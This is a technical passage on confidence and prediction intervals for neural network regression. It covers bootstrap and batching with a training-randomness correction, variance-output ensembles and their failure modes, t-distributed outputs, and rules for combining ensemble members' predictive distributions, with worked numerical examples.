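Extra resamples make the interval narrower but don't necessarily improve its coverage. *Bootstrap in High Dimension with Low Computation* (2022) found no clear trend in the coverage error as the number of resamples changed. In Lam's test on a linear regression with 100 coefficients, the coverage of nominal 95% intervals stayed between 94% and 97% as the number of resamples rose from 1 to 50. The standard bootstrap, which takes the interval from the quantiles of the resampled estimates, reached only 70% coverage with five resamples and 86% with ten.

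### When training is random as well

If m is the output of a single neural network, the error from its random initialization is part of both m − f(x) and every difference r_b − m, so these quantities are no longer independent.

Lam handles this by measuring the spread of the resampled outputs around their own mean, with B − 1 in the denominator, so the original model's training error drops out of S. The interval is still centred on the original prediction, but the t-distribution has B − 1 degrees of freedom, as with an ordinary ensemble. When each prediction averages several networks, the coverage is asymptotically exact if the original and resampled predictions average the same number of networks.

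The difficulty is the number of training runs. Bootstrapping a five-member ensemble with four resamples takes 25, five for the original ensemble and five for each resample. In Lam's tests on deep ensembles of five networks, the interval widths changed little once B reached 3 or 4, but Lam did not measure coverage in these tests. The closest evidence on coverage comes from a queueing simulation in which each prediction averaged 50 random runs. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true waiting time 93% to 94% of the time for B between 2 and 10.

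### Removing the training randomness

Huang and colleagues found a way to remove the random part of a prediction with one extra network in place of a whole ensemble:

1. Draw random starting weights and train a network on the real data.
2. Train an auxiliary network from the *same* starting weights on the same inputs, but with every outcome set to zero.
3. Subtract the auxiliary network's output for x from the first network's output.

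If the first network outputs 10.7 at x and the auxiliary network outputs 0.4, the corrected prediction is 10.7 − 0.4 = 10.3. The auxiliary network has learned to output zero at the training inputs, so any nonzero output at x is left over from its random initialization. The first network started from the same weights and its output contains the same leftover, which the subtraction removes.

The exact argument uses neural tangent kernel theory, which says that an extremely wide network trained in small steps behaves like a linear model. Let s be the function that the network computes before training. The trained network's output is then

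m(x) = s(x) + A(outcomes − s at the training inputs),

where A is a fixed linear rule that turns values at the training inputs into a prediction at x. The auxiliary network, whose outcomes are all zero, gives

a(x) = s(x) + A(0 − s at the training inputs).

Subtracting leaves A(outcomes), in which s no longer appears. The average of s over random starts is zero, so A(outcomes) is also the average prediction of an infinitely large deep ensemble. (If the untrained networks don't average zero, the auxiliary network trains on their average output, and the final step subtracts only its deviation from that average.)

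The correction also improved predictions on simulated data. With 16 inputs and 1,024 examples, the mean squared error was 0.0032 for one network, 0.0019 for an ensemble of two, 0.0012 for an ensemble of five and 0.0007 for the corrected network. The correction takes as much computation as the ensemble of two.

Once the training randomness is removed, only the data error remains, and both batching and the cheap bootstrap work in their simple forms. With corrected predictions, batching trains two networks per batch and still has K − 1 degrees of freedom. The cheap bootstrap trains two networks on the original data and two on each resample, and still has B degrees of freedom.

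These intervals require at least four networks, from either two batches or one resample. With four, both versions have one degree of freedom and a multiplier of 12.7, so the interval is valid but usually too wide to be useful. Huang and colleagues tested four batches (eight networks) and four resamples (ten networks).

### Coverage in tests

The main test used between 2 and 16 inputs and between 128 and 1,024 examples. The true function was the sum of the sines of the inputs, and the noise was tiny. For each of the 16 combinations of input count and example count, Huang and colleagues generated 100 data sets and counted how often the interval at one fixed test input contained the true function value. They compared their methods with a dropout method, which makes repeated predictions while randomly switching off parts of one network. The table gives the coverage averaged over the 16 combinations,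 with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Method | Nominal 95% | Nominal 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Batching with correction | 97% (95–99%) | 94% (92–96%) |
| Cheap bootstrap with correction | 99% (97–100%) | 97% (94–99%) |
| Dropout | 93% (86–99%) | 88% (80–97%) |

Huang and colleagues count any coverage at or above the nominal level as a success, and both of their methods achieved this in every case. Judged by calibration, which is stricter, the intervals were too wide, especially those of the cheap bootstrap. This is probably because the correction is exact only for infinitely wide networks. Any training error left in the original prediction enters every difference r_b − m and inflates S. The dropout intervals came closer to the nominal level on average, but their coverage was unpredictable. With 16 inputs and 1,024 examples, they were about twice as wide as the batching intervals and still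 covered only 87% at a nominal 95%.

Each figure comes from only 100 repetitions, so an observed coverage of 95% is compatible with a true coverage of 89% to 98%.

On another simulated function, with four inputs, the cheap bootstrap intervals were biased. They centred on about 0.037 at every sample size, while the true value at the test input was 0.0399. As the data grew from 128 to 1,024 examples, the 95% intervals narrowed from 0.044 to 0.017. Their coverage fell from 100% to 94%, and that of the 90% intervals fell from 98% to 87%, as expected when the standard error shrinks but the bias stays constant. The batching intervals in the same test centred on 0.040 and didn't show this decline.

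For a test closer to real data, Huang and colleagues treated the recorded outcomes in the Boston, Concrete and Energy datasets as the truth and added fresh artificial noise to them 40 times. At 15 test inputs, the nominal 95% intervals covered the recorded value 97.5% to 100% of the time with batching, 92.5% to 100% with the cheap bootstrap and 67.5% to 90% with dropout.

### What the intervals cover and what they cost

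All these confidence intervals are for a value of the function, not for a new outcome y. Their width shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so they contain a smaller share of new outcomes as the data grow. For the corrected networks, the exact target is the prediction that the same training would reach with unlimited data, which equals f(x) only if the network can represent f and the penalty on the weights is negligible.

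The guarantees also need a large sample and an extremely wide network. Huang and colleagues used 32 hidden neurons per training example, or 32,768 for the largest data sets. At the same ratio, a million examples would require 32 million neurons. They describe their work as equivalent to uncertainty quantification for linearized networks, and they kept the weights close to their starting values during training, whereas the weights of practical networks often move far from theirs. Repeating the correction from a few random starts would be a check that needs little extra computation. If the corrected predictions still differ noticeably, training randomness remains and the simple formulas don't apply.

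The table compares the cost of typical versions.

| Method | Networks trained | Examples per network | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble of five | 5 | all | 4 |
| Bootstrap ensemble of five | 5 | a resample | 4 |
| Four batches with correction | 8 | a quarter | 3 |
| Cheap bootstrap, four resamples, with correction | 10 | all or a resample | 4 |
| Ensemble of five, four resamples | 25 | all or a resample | 3 |

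If training time is proportional to the number of examples, training the eight batch networks takes as long as training two networks on all the data, so batching takes the least training time of the methods in the table. But each network learns from a quarter of the data, so its predictions may be much worse when data are scarce. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend batching for large data sets and the cheap bootstrap for small ones.

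## Adding the noise in the data

The intervals from batching and the cheap bootstrap leave out the noise in the data. The usual way to include it is to have every ensemble member predict it.

### Why the spread contains no noise

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 sales of nearly identical houses, whose prices have a standard deviation of $50,000. A network trained on squared error does best by predicting the average price, and 1,000 sales determine that average to within about $1,600 (50,000/√1000). Five ensemble members that all predict close to this average will differ little from each other, even though the next sale could easily be $50,000 away from it.

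Noise can still affect the spread indirectly, because members may fit the random highs and lows in the outcomes differently where data are scarce. But this disagreement reflects how hard it is to estimate the average outcome, and it can be much smaller than the noise.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured the effect on Year Prediction MSD, a dataset for estimating a song's release year from features of its sound. They trained five networks on squared error and computed intervals from the mean and variance of the five outputs, using the normal distribution's multipliers. The 80% intervals contained only 20% of the test outcomes. If the errors were normal and the spread were the same for every song, the typical error would be about five times the spread. The ensemble's root-mean-square error was 8.9 years, so the spread would be less than two years.

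### The variance output and its loss

The remedy is the variance output v(x), which each network learns together with its mean output m(x). For a training example with outcome y, the loss is

½·log v(x) + (y − m(x))² / (2·v(x)).

Apart from a constant, this is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, the negative logarithm of the probability density that a normal distribution with mean m(x) and variance v(x) assigns to y. A low value means that the predicted distribution made the actual outcome likely.

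The second term is the squared error divided by twice the predicted variance v. If it were the whole loss, the network could bring it close to zero by predicting an enormous variance everywhere. The first term prevents this because it grows with v. If v were fixed at the same value for all inputs, the first term would be constant and minimizing the loss would be the same as minimizing squared error, so training on squared error amounts to assuming equal noise everywhere.

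The loss for one example is lowest when v equals the squared error. For many examples with the same input, the best v is the average of their squared errors. For the earlier outcomes 9 and 11, with a predicted mean of 10, both squared errors are 1, and the average loss is 0.50 at v = 1, 0.82 at v = 4 and 1.31 at v = 0.25. For the outcomes 0 and 20, the best v is 100. Training on squared error alone would give a prediction of 10 in both cases, but the variance output distinguishes them. Training doesn't require measurements of the noise.

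A variance must be positive, so Lakshminarayanan and colleagues passed the second output through log(1 + eᶻ), which is always above zero, and added a tiny minimum variance, such as 0.000001.

As the simulation by Jiménez and colleagues showed, the network's own errors also raise v(x), so it is not a pure measure of noise.

### The total variance

Each member now predicts a normal distribution with mean m_i(x) and variance v_i(x). Lakshminarayanan and colleagues treat the ensemble as an equally weighted mixture, so an outcome comes from picking a member at random and then drawing from its distribution. The variance of this outcome is the average of its square minus the square of its average.

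1. For member i, the average square of an outcome is v_i + m_i².
2. Over all members, it is the average of the v_i plus the average of the m_i².
3. Subtracting the square of the overall mean gives

total variance = average of v_i + (average of m_i² − mean²).

The expression in brackets is the variance of the members' means, with M in the denominator. The total variance is therefore the average predicted noise variance plus the variance between members.

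In the running example, suppose the members' variance outputs are 3.1, 3.4, 3.9, 4.2 and 5.4, which average 4. The variance of the five means is 7.5/5 = 1.5. The total variance is 4 + 1.5 = 5.5, so the standard deviation is 2.35. The standard recipe replaces the mixture with a single normal distribution with mean 10.7 and variance 5.5. The 95% interval is then 10.7 ± 1.96·2.35 = 10.7 ± 4.60, or 6.1 to 15.3.

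This recipe uses the multiplier of the normal distribution rather than a t-distribution, even though five members give only a rough estimate of the variance between them. When noise dominates, this makes the interval only slightly too narrow. A standard approximation for adding a known variance to an estimated one gives the total about 54 effective degrees of freedom, from 5.5² / (1.5²/4). With the corresponding t-multiplier of 2.00, the interval would widen only to ±4.70. If the noise variance were 0.5, there would be about 7 effective degrees of freedom, and the half-width would grow from 2.77 to 3.34.

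The recipe also counts the members' own errors almost in full, although averaging the members removes most of them. For five members, it adds about 0.8σ² on average, but those errors contribute only 0.2σ² to the variance of the mean's error. The extra 0.6σ² can help make up for the shared error, which the recipe ignores. In the tests by Sluijterman and colleagues, the data error alone had a variance of 0.6σ² to 1.0σ², so the two mistakes would roughly cancel or leave the total somewhat too small.

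In the earlier case with R = 9, the plain nominal 95% t-interval from five members contained y only 63% of the time. The standard recipe's interval contains y about 94% of the time if the variance outputs are exactly right.

### What variance outputs achieved in tests

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared ensembles with and without variance outputs on ten regression datasets. The table shows the average test loss (lower is better) for five of them.

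| Dataset | Five networks, squared error | Ten networks, squared error | One network with variance output | Five networks with variance outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 16.07 | 8.96 | 3.22 | 3.06 |
| Power | 35.78 | 22.04 | 2.82 | 2.79 |
| Protein | 40.98 | 25.73 | 2.87 | 2.83 |
| Kin8nm | 2.12 | 0.11 | −1.11 | −1.20 |
| Naval | −5.68 | −5.85 | −5.65 | −5.63 |

On four of these datasets, a single network with a variance output did far better than ten networks without one. The exception is Naval, where the spread of the ten networks' predictions was enough by itself. Its outcomes come from a simulator of a ship's engine and so contain almost no noise.

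The variance outputs sometimes made the central prediction worse. On a dataset on building energy use, the root-mean-square error was 1.61 for five networks trained on squared error and 2.09 for five with variance outputs. On the protein data it rose from 4.49 to 4.71, but on the yacht data it fell from 2.78 to 1.58. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues attribute the higher errors to training on the likelihood rather than the squared error.

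Young and Keshav (2026), in *Calibrated Uncertainty for Wall-to-Wall Biomass Mapping with Neural Processes*, made the same comparison for forest biomass. NASA's GEDI mission uses a laser in orbit to estimate how much plant material a forest holds, but only at scattered spots about 25 metres wide. Young and Keshav used satellite images to predict the values at other spots in a region of the Colombian Amazon. They trained ensembles of five networks, once on squared error and once with variance outputs, and repeated everything with ten random seeds. The test areas lay apart from the training areas, so the networks could not rely on nearby training points.

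The table shows how many outcomes fell within one, two and three predicted standard deviations of the prediction.

| | Squared error | With variance outputs | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one | 41.8% | 71.4% | 68.3% |
| Within two | 69.8% | 90.5% | 95.4% |
| Within three | 82.3% | 96.5% | 99.7% |
| Standard deviation of scaled errors | 10.3 | 1.76 | 1 |

A scaled error is the error divided by the predicted standard deviation. If the predictions were calibrated, the scaled errors would have a standard deviation of 1. Variance outputs reduced this standard deviation from 10.3 to 1.76, so by this measure the errors were still 76% larger than predicted.

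Coverage is too low at two and three standard deviations, although the 71.4% coverage within one standard deviation would, on its own, suggest that the intervals are slightly too wide. Most errors were about as large as predicted or smaller, but a minority were much larger. For a user who wants 95% intervals, the second row matters more than the first.

Adding variance outputs did not reduce accuracy here. In the transformed units used for training, the ensemble explained 73% of the variation in biomass with variance outputs and 71% without them. Training took about 55% longer with them.

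Young and Keshav blame the remaining miscalibration on the networks' inputs, because each member predicts from the satellite data at one location without using nearby laser measurements. Their own model, which uses those measurements, had scaled errors with a standard deviation of 0.997. However, 79.1% of outcomes fell within one standard deviation and only 98.0% within three, so its errors were not normally distributed either.

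### Variances that shrink to zero

The loss has a weakness when the network is large enough to reproduce every training outcome, noise included. Once y − m(x) is zero, only ½·log v(x) remains, and it falls without limit as v approaches zero. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) points out that the variance shrinks faster and faster, because the loss pushes it down more strongly as it gets smaller. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 but the network misses its training outcomes by only 0.1, the best v for those outcomes is 0.01. On new data, the predicted standard deviation of 0.1 is at least 20 times too small.

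Averaging the members does not fix this, since the average of five variances near zero is also near zero. Only the variance between members remains, and it does not measure noise.

Jordahn and colleagues trained single networks on 13 prediction tasks, ten of them about properties of molecules. For one of these properties, the average loss on test data was 281, which means the typical error was more than 20 times the predicted standard deviation. Multiplying all the predicted variances by a single factor, chosen on data kept out of training, lowered the loss to −1.94. So the network had often ranked the cases correctly by uncertainty and had only got the scale wrong. Rescaling changed little on two tabular datasets, one about house prices and the other the song data. Jordahn and colleagues suspect that training on these stopped before the networks had begun to reproduce the noise.

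Their own remedy goes further. They train the network on squared error alone, freeze it and then fit the variance on held-out data, where the network's errors are as large as they will be in use. It works as follows:

1. Run the held-out examples through the frozen network and record the values in each of its layers.
2. For each layer, fit a simple linear formula that predicts the variance from those values, using the same Gaussian loss.
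3. For a new input, mix the normal distributions that result from the different layers. They all have the same mean, and only their variances differ.

Using several layers matters because a network trained only to predict the mean may lose information about the noise. For example, if the mean depends only on a house's size and the noise only on its age, the last layer may not retain age because it doesn't help predict the mean. In the tests, the linear formula usually worked poorly on the last layer and better on the middle layers. A more flexible formula recovered the lost performance from the last layer on 10 of the 13 tasks, so the information was mostly still there, but in a form that a linear formula could not use.

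The method had the lowest loss on 10 of the 13 tasks, even though Jordahn and colleagues had rescaled the competing networks on the same held-out data. On one molecular property, it was still ahead with only 200 held-out examples. Averaged over all tasks, its nominal 95% intervals contained 96.8% of outcomes. A version that used all layers in one formula had intervals about a third narrower, but they contained 93.2% of outcomes. These intervals came from single networks and did not include model uncertainty, which an ensemble would add.

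### Means that stop improving

A different problem affects the mean. During training, an example's pull on m(x) is its error divided by the predicted variance,

(y − m(x)) / v(x).

With squared error, examples with larger errors pull harder, but here the reverse can happen. If v matches the squared error, the pull is one divided by the error, so an error of 0.3 gives a pull of about 3 and an error of 0.01 gives a pull of 100. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) describe this as a vicious circle in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*. The network fits some regions first, so their variance drops and their weight rises, while the other regions keep a high variance and lose more and more influence on training.

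They demonstrated this on a sine wave of height 0.4 with noise of standard deviation 0.01. A network trained on squared error fitted the wave perfectly within 100,000 updates. With the Gaussian loss, part of the wave was still badly fitted after ten million updates, and the network compensated for the misfit by predicting a large variance there. The effective chance of drawing an example from that region had fallen to about a hundredth of its normal value.

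Giving noisy examples less weight is sensible when the noise is real, since their outcomes carry little information about f(x). But the loss gives less weight to poorly fitted examples in the same way, even when they aren't noisy. In a simulation of pushing an object, Seitzer and colleagues found that the network had in effect ignored the most important examples, where something physically interesting happened.

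A remedy called β-NLL multiplies each example's loss by v(x) to the power β, a factor that is treated as a constant during training. With β = 0, this is the ordinary Gaussian loss. With β = 1, the variance cancels out of the gradient for the mean, which becomes the same as with squared error. The recommended starting point is β = 0.5. On the data about buildings, the root-mean-square error was 2.25 with the ordinary loss, 1.12 with β = 0.5 and 0.92 with plain squared error. Across 12 datasets, the ordinary loss was statistically tied with the most accurate method on 5, and β = 0.5 was tied with it on 7.

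Other remedies also change how the two outputs interact:

- Blocking the variance from influencing the mean. *CAAL* (2026), a study on choosing which atmospheric data to label, describes a method called Faithful, in which the variance part of the loss can change neither the mean output nor the layers that both outputs share. In the tests of Jordahn and colleagues it kept the accuracy of squared error, but its loss was worse than that of the ordinary method on all ten molecular properties.
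- Predicting m/v and −1/(2v) in place of m and v. In a small test in *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025), the usual form gave a variance that collapsed away from the training data, while this form kept it roughly constant. The predicted mean also behaved differently, and settled to a constant where the usual form continued in a straight line.
- Tuning the penalties on the weights. *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (2025) reports that networks with variance outputs behaved inconsistently from run to run and from one penalty strength to another, and reduces the search for good penalties from two dimensions to one. Separately trained networks often switched from one type of behaviour to another at different penalty strengths, so members of an ensemble with identical settings could differ more than their designer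 expects.

It can also help to predict the mean and the variance with one shared network. In *Heteroscedastic Neural Networks for Path Loss Prediction with Link-Specific Uncertainty* (2025), which predicts how much a radio signal weakens as it travels, a fully shared network had an average validation loss of 3.37 over 60 training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Separate networks had an average loss of 3.46, with a standard deviation of 0.21.

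It is unclear how serious the problem with the mean is for large modern networks. Jordahn and colleagues found that networks trained with the ordinary Gaussian loss predicted the mean about as accurately as networks trained on squared error, provided that training continued until the mean stopped improving. They suspect that other researchers stopped training when the validation loss was lowest, which can happen long before the mean stops improving because the variance has started to shrink. Stopping early can't explain the failure on the sine wave, where training ran for ten million updates. But Seitzer and colleagues saw better fits with larger networks, so network size may explain much of the difference. A cautious user can train members until their squared error on held-out data stops falling and then correct the scale of the variances.

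### Noise that follows a t-distribution

The biomass results also raise doubts about the normal distribution. If the scaled errors were normal and 71.4% of them lay within one unit, then 96.7% would lie within two and 99.9% within three. The actual shares were 90.5% and 96.5%. A t-distribution with the same 71.4% within one unit would have 89.8% within two and 95.0% within three if it had two degrees of freedom, or 91.9% and 97.0% if it had three, so the results lie between these two. The noise might have heavy tails, or the networks might have misjudged the variance at some locations. Coverage figures cannot distinguish between these explanations.

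Heavy tails are a problem for the Gaussian loss because a few extreme outcomes can force the predicted variance up for all similar inputs. Pourkamali-Anaraki (2025), in *Probabilistic Neural Networks (PNNs) with t-Distributed Outputs*, therefore gives a single network three outputs, which are the centre m, the scale σ and the degrees of freedom ν of a t-distribution. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the density. The part of it that contains the error is

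((ν + 1)/2) · log(1 + (y − m)² / (νσ²)).

For small errors, this is close to the Gaussian term. With ν = 3, an error of one σ adds 0.58 to the loss, compared with 0.5 under the Gaussian loss, while an error of ten σ adds 7.1, compared with 50. The remaining terms, which do not contain the error, keep σ and ν from drifting to extreme values. As ν grows, the loss approaches the Gaussian one, so the network can still produce a nearly normal distribution where that fits best. The interval for a new outcome is m ± t·σ, where t is the multiplier for the network's own ν.

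The network's degrees of freedom, ν, describe how often extreme outcomes occur and can differ from one input to the next. They are unrelated to the M − 1 degrees of freedom of the t-interval, which depend only on the number of members. Training more members would not change ν, and more data would only improve the estimate of it.

The same formula appears in both cases because a normal variable with an uncertain variance follows a t-distribution. In the t-interval, the variance of the members' errors is fixed but not known exactly, whereas the variance of the noise can change from one outcome to the next because of factors missing from the inputs. For example, two houses with the same size and age might differ in how eager their owners are to sell, and a few eager sellers would produce unusually low prices.

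Pourkamali-Anaraki compared the t-network with a network that had a normal distribution as its output, at a target coverage of 90%. The first test used artificial data in which 10% of the points had extra noise. In the second, the networks predicted the exam performance of 10,000 students on a scale from 10 to 100. The rows for the student data differ in the number of layers, each with 32 neurons.

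| Data | Normal output: coverage | Normal output: width | t output: coverage | t output: width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, with outliers | 95% | 6.36 | 95% | 5.20 |
| Students, one layer | 93.9% | 185.3 | 89.8% | 6.72 |
| Students, two layers | 96.1% | 94.8 | 89.6% | 6.70 |
| Students, three layers | 89.6% | 8.98 | 92.7% | 7.02 |

On the artificial data, the t-network's intervals were 18% narrower with the same coverage, which is a plausible benefit from heavier tails. The gaps on the student data are much larger, but an interval 185 points wide on a 90-point scale is a sign of failed training rather than a mild mismatch in the tails. With three layers, the normal network's interval width fell to 8.98 at nearly the right coverage. The t-network was much less sensitive to the network's size, which is an advantage, but a better-trained normal network would probably have performed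 almost as well.

The results on smaller datasets are similar. On the concrete strength data, the normal network's intervals had a median width of 130 to 171, which is wider than the whole range of outcomes, and the t-network's had a median width of 19 to 35. Neither network reached 90% coverage consistently. On the buildings data, the t-network had a median coverage of 88% to 90% with widths of 6 to 8, and the normal network covered more than 90% with widths of 16 to 49. The ensemble of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had an average loss of 3.06 on the concrete data. A calibrated normal distribution with the same loss has a standard deviation of about 5.2 and a 90% interval about 17 wide, so a normal output can do much better on these data than it did here.

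Seitzer and colleagues separately tested a different t-based loss on 12 datasets. When they scored the whole predicted distribution, it was statistically indistinguishable from the best method on 10 datasets, compared with 3 for the ordinary Gaussian loss. When they scored the accuracy of the mean, each loss was statistically indistinguishable from the best on 5. The t-distribution therefore seems to describe outcomes better without fitting the mean better.

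All these t-networks are single networks, so their intervals don't account for disagreement between members. An ensemble of them could use the total variance formula, with each member's noise variance equal to σ²·ν/(ν − 2). With σ = 1.5 and ν = 3, for example, this variance is 6.75, three times σ². The formula fails when ν is 2 or less, because the variance of the t-distribution is then infinite. Pourkamali-Anaraki's network only keeps ν above 1, so an ensemble built from it could produce an infinite total variance at some inputs. To avoid this, its designer would have to keep ν above 2 or merge the members' distributions without using their variances.

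## Combining the members' predicted distributions

The standard method merges the members' normal distributions into a single normal distribution with the total variance. Other methods differ mainly in how much the interval widens when the members disagree.

### Averaging probabilities or quantiles

Two functions describe member i's distribution. F_i(y) is the probability of an outcome of at most y. The quantile function Q_i(p) works in the opposite direction and gives the value that the outcome stays below with probability p. For a normal distribution with mean m_i and variance v_i,

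Q_i(p) = m_i + z_p·√v_i,

where z_p is −1.96 for p = 2.5% and 1.96 for p = 97.5%. Three simple rules for merging the members use these functions:

- Average the probabilities, F(y) = (1/M) Σ F_i(y). This gives the mixture that underlies the standard recipe, which forecasters also call the linear pool.
- Average the quantiles, Q(p) = (1/M) Σ Q_i(p). Statisticians call this Vincentization, after a biologist who used it in 1912.
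- Take the median of the quantiles, Q(p) = median of Q_i(p). The COVID-19 Forecast Hub used this rule.

Suppose every member in the running example predicts noise with a standard deviation of 2, so each member's own 95% interval is its output ± 3.92. The merged intervals are as follows.

| Rule | 95% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Average of quantiles | 10.7 ± 3.92, or 6.8 to 14.6 | 7.8 |
| Median of quantiles | 10.2 ± 3.92, or 6.3 to 14.1 | 7.8 |
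| Mixture | 6.3 to 15.5 | 9.2 |
| Mixture treated as one normal distribution | 10.7 ± 4.60, or 6.1 to 15.3 | 9.2 |

When the members are normal, averaging their quantiles gives another normal distribution. Its mean is the average of the m_i and its standard deviation is the average of the √v_i, so its width doesn't depend on how far apart the members' means are. If the five means had been 5, 8, 10.7, 13.4 and 16.4, the interval would still be 10.7 ± 3.92, but the mixture's interval would have become much wider.

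Fakoor, Kim and colleagues (2021) review the theory behind this difference in *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression*. The mixture and the quantile average always have the same mean, and the variance of the quantile average is never larger. For normal members, the mixture's variance exceeds it by the variance of the members' means plus the variance of their standard deviations. Quantile averaging also tends to give thinner tails, and so less probability to extreme outcomes.

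The median of quantiles also leaves out disagreement between members, and it is less affected by a stray one. Suppose the fifth member's variance output fails, giving a standard deviation of 20 instead of 2. The quantile average widens to ±10.98 and the mixture, treated as a normal distribution, to about ±18. The medians of the five lower ends and the five upper ends are 5.98 and 14.12, so the median interval hardly changes. However, its ends come from different members, and the combined distribution is no longer exactly normal. Fakoor and colleagues cite a proof that, among rules that combine each quantile level separately, only averaging always preserves the members' common shape.

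Whether the normal shape is worth preserving depends on why the members predict normal distributions. If the noise is normal, the merged distribution should be too. If the designer chose the normal distribution only for convenience, quantile averaging carries that unjustified assumption into the merged distribution.

### When one normal distribution is a poor substitute

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replaced the mixture with a single normal distribution to make quantiles easy to compute. The exact ends of a mixture's interval have no formula, so finding them takes a numerical search for the values where F(y) equals 2.5% and 97.5%. *Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models* uses the same kind of shortcut and describes its interval as a normal summary of a mixture that is generally not normal.

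In the running example, the shortcut does little harm. It lowers both ends of the interval by about 0.2 and barely changes its width, because the noise is large enough to blur the gap between the stray member and the others.

With a noise standard deviation of 0.3, the members form two separate groups, four near 10 and one at 13.1. The total variance is 0.09 + 1.5 = 1.59, so the shortcut's interval is 10.7 ± 2.47, or 8.2 to 13.2. The mixture's own interval is 9.4 to 13.4. The shortcut's interval includes values below 9, to which every member gives very little probability. Its upper end falls near the middle of the fifth member's distribution, so about 8% of the mixture's probability lies above it instead of the intended 2.5%. The shortcut also puts 19% of its probability between 11.5 and 12.5, where the mixture has less than 1%.

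Neither kind of interval describes two groups well. Two ranges, 9.3 to 11.0 and 12.6 to 13.6, contain about 96% of the mixture's probability with a combined length of 2.7, compared with 4.1 for the mixture's single interval.

Averaging the quantiles here gives 10.7 ± 0.59, or 10.1 to 11.3. This interval leaves out the outputs of three of the five members and contains only 38% of the mixture's probability. The median of quantiles, 10.2 ± 0.59, covers the larger group but leaves out the fifth member, which is right if that member's training run failed but dangerous otherwise. When the noise is small compared with the spread between members, users should look at the individual members before choosing a rule.

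### Mixing calibrated members

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, prove that a mixture of calibrated distributions that differ from one another is too wide. The proof uses the probability integral transform, which is the probability a forecast gave to outcomes at or below the one that occurred. If the forecast is calibrated, the transform is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12. The variance is smaller when the forecast is too wide, because outcomes then fall too often near the forecast's middle.

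For a mixture, the transform is the average of the members' transforms. Suppose the outcome in the running example is 13, again with a noise standard deviation of 2. The probability of an outcome up to 13 is 95% under the first member's distribution and 48% under the fifth's. The average over all five members is 84%. Averaging moves extreme values towards the middle because an outcome is seldom equally far out in every member's distribution.

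An average of several variables, each with variance 1/12, has a variance of at most 1/12, and reaches 1/12 only if the variables are perfectly correlated. Perfectly correlated variables that are each spread evenly between 0 and 1 would be equal, which contradicts the assumption that the members differ. The average's variance is therefore below 1/12, so the mixture distribution is too wide.

The size of the effect depends on what the members' variances include. Suppose each member is calibrated by itself with a variance of 4, of which its own error contributes 1. Averaging five members removes four fifths of the own-error variance, so the combined prediction has an error variance of 3.2. Quantile averaging keeps the variance at 4, which is too large. The mixture adds the variance between members, which averages 0.8, for a total of 4.8. The nominal 95% intervals then contain the outcome about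 97% of the time with quantile averaging and 98% with the mixture.

Now suppose that the variance outputs contain only the noise, with a variance of 4, and that the members also have a shared error with variance 0.8 and own errors with variance 1. The error variance of the combined prediction is 4 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 5. Quantile averaging still uses 4 and covers about 92% of outcomes, while the mixture uses 4.8 and covers between 94% and 95%. The 0.8 that the mixture adds now makes up for most of the variance the members left out. The mixture helps even more when the members have fitted the noise in their training data and so predict variances that are far too small. Gneiting and Ranjan suggest that this explains much of the mixture's practical success, since the distributions people combine are often too narrow.

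No choice of weights can rescue a mixture if all its members are too wide, because the mixture is always at least as wide, relative to the outcomes, as the narrowest member is. Gneiting and Ranjan therefore examine two corrections:

- The spread-adjusted pool shrinks or stretches each member's distribution around its own centre by a factor c before mixing. In the running example, c = 0.79 would reduce the total variance from 5.5 to 4.
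- The beta-transformed pool passes the mixture's probabilities through the cumulative function of a beta distribution, a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1 with two adjustable parameters. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, explains that with equal parameters above 1 this raises probabilities above one half and lowers those below it. If both parameters are 2, for example, a probability of 2.5% becomes 0.2%, which narrows the distribution.

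Both corrections need outcomes for fitting their parameters. According to *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025), the beta-transformed version is less widely used than the plain mixture.

### Tests on neural networks

*Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles* (Schulz and Lerch, 2022) compares mixtures with quantile averaging for three types of network. The first outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution. The second outputs the coefficients of a smooth curve that serves as the quantile function. The third outputs a histogram, dividing the possible outcomes into bins and predicting a probability for each.

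Schulz and Lerch used the continuous ranked probability score, which integrates the squared difference between the predicted F(y) and a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the actual outcome. It rewards both calibration and narrowness, and lower is better. In the simulations, the best possible forecast was known, so they reported improvements as a share of the gap between the average member's score and the best possible forecast's score. An improvement of 100% would mean a perfect match with the true distribution.

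They simulated each scenario 50 times, with 6,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, and trained up to 40 members of each type. In the first scenario, the outcome was a linear function of five inputs plus normal noise whose size depended on the inputs. For the normal-output networks, quantile averaging closed up to 12.5% of the gap and the mixture closed at most 2.5%. These members were already well calibrated, so the mixture's extra width was mostly a disadvantage, as the theorem predicts. Quantile averaging kept the members' average width, but its more accurate centre raised their coverage, which had been slightly too low.

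The histogram networks were much too wide in this scenario, with intervals more than twice as long as those of the best possible forecast. Neither the mixture nor plain quantile averaging could correct that. Schulz and Lerch therefore extended quantile averaging to

Q(p) = a + w·Σ Q_i(p),

where the shift a and the weight w are fitted on validation data. With w = 1/M and a = 0, this is plain quantile averaging. A smaller w narrows the distribution and also moves its centre, which a can correct. In the running example, w = 0.22 instead of 0.2 would widen the interval from ±3.92 to ±4.31 and move its centre to 11.77, and a = −1.07 would bring the centre back to 10.7. Fitting w removed the excess width of the histogram networks, though their forecasts remained worse than those of the other two types.

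The second scenario had a nonlinear function and strongly skewed noise, so no normal distribution could fit it. For the normal-output networks, the mixture performed best this time, even though its intervals were the widest and its coverage was further from the nominal level. Schulz and Lerch don't explain this result. One possible reason is that averaging the quantiles of normal distributions always gives another normal distribution, which can't match the skewed noise. The mixture and quantile averaging performed about equally well for the smooth-curve networks, and quantile averaging was better for the histogram networks. No rule produced calibrated forecasts for all three types of network.
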